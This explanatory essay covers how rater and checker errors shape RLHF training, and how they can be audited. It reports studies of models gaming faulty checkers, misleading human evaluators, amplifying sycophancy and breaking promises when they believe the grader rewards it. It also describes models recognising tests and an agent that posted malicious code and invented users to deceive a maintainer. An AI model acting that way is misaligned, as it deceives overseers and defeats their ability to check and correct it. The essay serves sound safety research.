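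A company can tell the two kinds of record apart by asking whether the result could have been bad. A certificate that every overseer attended training will nearly always show a good result. A report that an expert read 3,000 unflagged conversations and judged two of them harmful might be embarrassing, and the reading takes about 150 hours at three minutes per conversation. If the signed statement has to include the sample size, how the company drew the sample, the errors found and what happened next, the supervisor can't complete it without doing the audit.

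Even then, a supervisor's signature might add nothing beyond what the audit achieves. A company with many review teams could test this by having supervisors sign for half of the teams, chosen at random, while auditing all of them the same way. After three months, it could compare how many planted cases each half caught, how many harmless items each half flagged and how many hours the supervisors spent on forms.

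## When the reviewed system is trained on its reviewers' judgements

A contract reviewer's judgements don't change the documents. When two new teams re-read part of the Verizon collection, they saw the same emails as the original attorneys, including the ones those attorneys had missed. When raters judge a model in training, the developer uses their choices to alter it, so whatever they tend to approve becomes more common in the next batch of answers they see. If they tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, the model will probably make that mistake more often.

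Training on ratings usually takes two steps. The developer first builds a *reward model*, a program that learns to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The reward model learns the raters' mistakes along with their good judgement and cannot tell them apart.

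### Two workforces with the same error rate

Suppose two workforces each compare the same 1,000 pairs of answers, and each pair has one right answer and one wrong one. In 100 of the pairs, the wrong answer sounds confident and the right one sounds hesitant. The first workforce errs at random on 10 per cent of all pairs. The second always chooses the confident wrong answer but judges the other 900 pairs correctly.

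| | Random errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices in 900 ordinary pairs | about 90 | 0 |
| Wrong choices in 100 pairs with a confident wrong answer | about 10 | 100 |
| **Average error rate** | **10%** | **10%** |
| Pairs decided wrongly by a majority of 3 raters | 2.8% | 10% |
| Pairs decided wrongly by a majority of 5 raters | 0.9% | 10% |
| Pairs decided wrongly by a majority of 11 raters | 0.03% | 10% |
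| How often two raters agree | 82% | 100% |

More ratings solve the first workforce's problem because independent errors cancel out, but they make the second workforce's problem worse because the reward model is trained more strongly to score confident wrong answers above hesitant right ones. An audit that reported only the average error rate would show no difference between the two workforces, and a manager who judged them by how often reviewers agreed would prefer the second.

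Real raters fall somewhere in between, but even a small shared bias can have a large effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what would happen if stressful work made raters favour replies that offer immediate comfort. Suppose raters make a fifth of their choices under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting reply. The overall preference for that reply rises by 3 points (0.20 × 0.15), from 50 to 53 per cent. Under the usual model of paired choices, the reward model will then score the comforting reply higher by

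log(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

In ideal training, this multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. A model that originally gave each reply half the time would end up giving the comforting one 77 per cent of the time with λ at 0.1, and 92 per cent with λ at 0.05. These values of λ are illustrative, and real training only approximates the formula.

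Hiring more raters from the same agencies wouldn't change the 3-point shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of only 0.1 between members of a group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The effect of strain is still a hypothesis, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from real preference raters and most reports of distress come from content moderators. But the arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share.

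### When a grader makes the same mistake every time

Researchers have tested the difference between random and consistent errors most directly with automatic checkers, because they can control exactly how a checker fails. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used a checker that rewarded correct answers, then introduced faults into it.

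When the checker made random errors, the models learned more slowly but mostly reached a similar level in the end. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format also did little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid the format. Consistently accepting wrong answers was much more damaging. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the final scores from this experiment:

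| Checker | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| No faults | 85.6% |
| Also accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Also accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

With "Certainly", the models mostly kept doing the arithmetic and added the word at the start. With "python", they learned to write something that looked like a computer program, followed by an arbitrary number.

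The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. A fault that a model rarely triggers at first can still ruin the training, because the model learns to trigger it more often. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept answers that were only close to correct, it was approving nearly every wrong answer within about 50 training steps. In contrast, a contract reviewer's misreading of one kind of email doesn't cause more of those emails to arrive.

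Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and concluded that the pattern of the checkers' errors matters more than their frequency. One model scored 72 per cent on a maths test after researchers reversed the verdicts on 40 per cent of its training questions, compared with 76 per cent without the errors. Random errors aren't always so harmless, though, and another model's performance collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent of the verdicts.

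People are less predictable than a checker that looks for one word, so their weaknesses may be harder for a model to exploit. But in RLHF, most of the scores the model is trained on come from a reward model, a program that, like the checker, gives the same answer the same score every time.

### Sorting errors by their effect

An audit of ratings needs to report what kind of mistakes raters make as well as how many. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that some errors in the reward used to train a model are harmful, some make almost no difference and some help. Overrating an answer that the model would almost never give has little effect. Underrating a mediocre answer can help, because it keeps the model from getting stuck on that answer before it has learned a better one. Ordinary accuracy scores count all errors equally. When Shang and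 colleagues weighted errors by likely harm, the scores usually predicted the results of training better, though sometimes still poorly.

A manager can begin with an ordinary blind audit of a random sample of answer pairs. For each mistake, the auditor records how the answer the rater wrongly preferred differed from the right one, such as by being longer, more confident, more flattering or closer to the user's own opinion. If the wrong answer is the more confident one in half of the sampled pairs, random mistakes should favour the more confident answer about half the time. If 40 to 60 out of 100 mistakes favour it, that could be chance, but 80 would show a clear bias.

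The auditor should also report error rates separately by topic and type of pair. Fifty pairs with a confident wrong answer would be enough to distinguish the two workforces in the table, since the first would get about five wrong and the second all 50. An audit of 10,000 pairs could not distinguish them if it reported only the average error rate. The manager can write pairs with confident wrong answers, as with other gold items, and make versions that differ only in tone.

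Once the manager finds a bias, more ratings from the same people won't remove it. The developer could change the rubric, give raters longer to check facts, send that kind of question to specialists or leave those ratings out of training. It could also tell the model which feedback is unreliable. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) labelled each training example with how far the model should trust the feedback on it, then asked the model for answers suited to a highly reliable judge. In two small experiments, one on arithmetic and one on news articles, this reduced flattery and political bias compared with training directly on the flawed feedback.

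The audit also needs new examples for every version of the model. Gupta and Joshi cite an automatic checker that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one. Human raters' detection rates may not fall as steeply, but testing raters on an older model's wrong answers can't show how well they catch a newer model's.

### Answers that become harder to judge

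*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiment on people. Participants judged a model's answers from before and after it was trained on human approval. In the reading test, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the programming test, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked. Participants didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct judgements.

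| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted verdicts of careful evaluators | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the system was trained on reviewers' judgements, reviewers approved more of its answers, but hardly any more of the answers were correct. In the first reading test, reviewers were right less than half the time. They weren't trying less hard, because they used the full three minutes both before and after the training and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

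When it defended a wrong answer, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward caused the problem. They also warn that a developer who checks a few answers by hand may be fooled as the evaluators were.

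The models were small by today's standards, the time limits were strict and there were only two tasks, so the size of the effect could be very different now. Its direction is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which describes approval as a flawed stand-in for good behaviour and lists flattery and hard-to-check answers among the results of training on approval.

Flattery is the best-understood case. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The replies that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

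They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies produced more flattery on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less on the others. Training on approval therefore strengthens whichever tendency the reward model scores higher, which isn't always flattery. An overall average would hide the group of questions on which flattery is growing.

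Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points when a reply agrees with a false belief. This requires reliably detecting such agreement during training, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied. They also suspect that people who rate answers to their own questions reward flattery more than independent raters do, because they may hold the false belief themselves. They haven't tested this, but a manager could easily do so by having someone else rate a sample of the same answers.

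### Models that anticipate the grader

In these experiments, a model can learn to exploit its graders without representing them, by repeating whatever earned a high score. More capable models sometimes reason about who is grading them and what the grader wants. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, from *reward-seeking*, in which it works out what will score well and acts on that. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly, for example by solving a programming problem honestly because it expects graders to catch cheating.

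Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI measured this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved partway through training (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

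| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. These versions had received no safety training, and their reinforcement learning was meant to improve their abilities, so the figures don't describe the o3 that customers used or the effect of human ratings alone. But they raise a problem that document reviewers don't have, because a reward-seeking model, unlike an email, could pass every test it recognises and act differently elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised even tests for reward-seeking as tests.

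In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a much broader warning, telling an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton are concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the risk at roughly even odds if development continues as fast as possible.

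His example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project, then invented other users to persuade its maintainer that the code was acceptable. The maintainer was in much the same position as an overseer who must approve an agent's action. One incident can't show that training on approval caused the deception, and none of the experiments above measures the chance of a takeover. But the experiments do support the narrower claim that models learn to satisfy their graders in ways their developers didn't intend.

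According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano also expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for only the next few generations of models. He thinks that after that, no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

### Nobody senior enough to decide

A law firm can treat its senior lawyer's ruling on a disputed document as the right answer, and an AI developer can do the same with rulings from whoever interprets its policies. This doesn't work for code or mathematical proofs, because a senior engineer can approve a program that fails and a professor can approve a proof that is invalid.

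Sometimes a developer lacks a reliable judge only because of money. In Wen and colleagues' reading test, evaluators had three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, while the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. A developer in this position can pay raters for more time, or hire a chemist to judge the chemistry, though it may be able to afford this only for an audit sample.

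Spending more on review won't help if a model's work goes beyond what any available expert can judge. According to Field, Hinton compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. An expert may still find an obvious mistake in such work, but finding none would be weak evidence that the work was right. Adding more senior tiers to the escalation process wouldn't change this, and it might make things worse, because the developer would be training the model on the blind spots of its most respected experts.

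### Giving raters AI help

One response is to use AI to help people judge AI. A model can divide a hard task into smaller ones, write test cases or criticise another model's answer. In a method called *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The idea is that a person who couldn't find a mistake alone may recognise it once a model points it out.

Wen and colleagues cite several encouraging studies. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that AI critics helped catch bugs in AI-written code. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped people supervise unreliable experts, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. But Wen and colleagues point out that most work on AI assistance hasn't tested it on subtle errors that mislead people. An exception they mention is a 2022 study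 of AI critiques by Saunders and colleagues.

Their own programming experiment shows how a tool can fail. The students could run each program and write their own tests. Before the model was trained on reviewers' judgements, its faulty programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, they could pass all three to five of a student's tests, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8 per cent of a much larger set. The original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the larger set, yet the student recognised it as faulty more easily because the code was clearer and failed straight away.

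The training had rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, and people also tend to write simple tests. Tools are therefore more useful when they check something the training didn't reward, such as handling unusual inputs.

Careful judgements from a debate study didn't prevent the problem either. In the first reading experiment, the reward model learned from verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected without a time limit. Training against it still raised people's approval of wrong answers from 41 to 65 per cent. The result shows that good judgements can lose much of their value when a developer trains a model against an imitation of them. The final test didn't measure whether debate works, because people had only three minutes and no debate to help them.

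A critic can also talk a rater into making a mistake. In the Redgrave document review, an expert changed ten decisions after reading a language model's reasons, and nobody knows how many of the changes were right. A developer can test for this by giving raters answers with known mistakes and known correct answers, and showing the critic's comments to half of the raters. Suppose the results for 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, are:

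| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 50 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Right answers rejected | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Total mistakes by raters | 95 (9.5%) | 160 (16%) |

The critic makes the raters less accurate overall but halves the number of wrong answers they approve. If the extra rejections are random, the developer may still do better to train on the judgements made with the critic, since wrongly accepting answers did far more damage than wrongly rejecting them in the arithmetic experiments. If the critic consistently rejects a particular kind of right answer, such as unusual but valid proofs, the model may learn to stop giving it, so here too the developer needs to know which mistakes the raters made.

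### Tasks with answers that don't depend on raters

Developers still have some reliable answers. A computer can check many sums, run a program or verify a formal proof, however clever the model that produced them. Experts can still judge much other work, and real outcomes settle some disagreements. For example, if a model predicts next month's sales, the company can compare the forecast with the accounts.

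Automatic checks also have limits. Gupta and Joshi report that maths checkers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject between 7 and 14 per cent of correct ones, often because of how the answers are written. Programming tests tend to make the opposite error and accept faulty code. In one study, an AI system made repeated attempts at a sample of software problems and, for 28.5 per cent of them, found a faulty fix that passed the tests. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

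Outcomes can be slow to appear and hard to interpret. A developer can't wait ten years to learn whether a bridge design was sound before rating the next answer, and a patient may recover despite bad advice. Outcomes also come too late to prevent the harm when an overseer approves a dangerous action.

Developers can use tasks with checkable answers to find out whether training is making a model's mistakes harder for raters to catch. After each round of training, a developer could use a thorough set of tests, kept out of training, to find 200 wrong programs written by the new model. Raters would judge these in the usual way, mixed with correct programs and without seeing the test results. If they approved 40 per cent of the wrong programs after one round and 60 per cent after the next, the increase would be 20 points, give or take 10. The developer would then have good reason to stop training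 on those ratings until it knew what the raters were missing.

A good result would be less conclusive, because raters might do well on programs, which they can run, and badly on medical or legal advice, which they can't test this way. A reward-seeking model might also be more careful on tasks that look checkable. The developer could partly address this by having specialists spend several hours on a small random sample of the work that is harder to check, without telling the raters or giving the model any sign of which answers the specialists will check.
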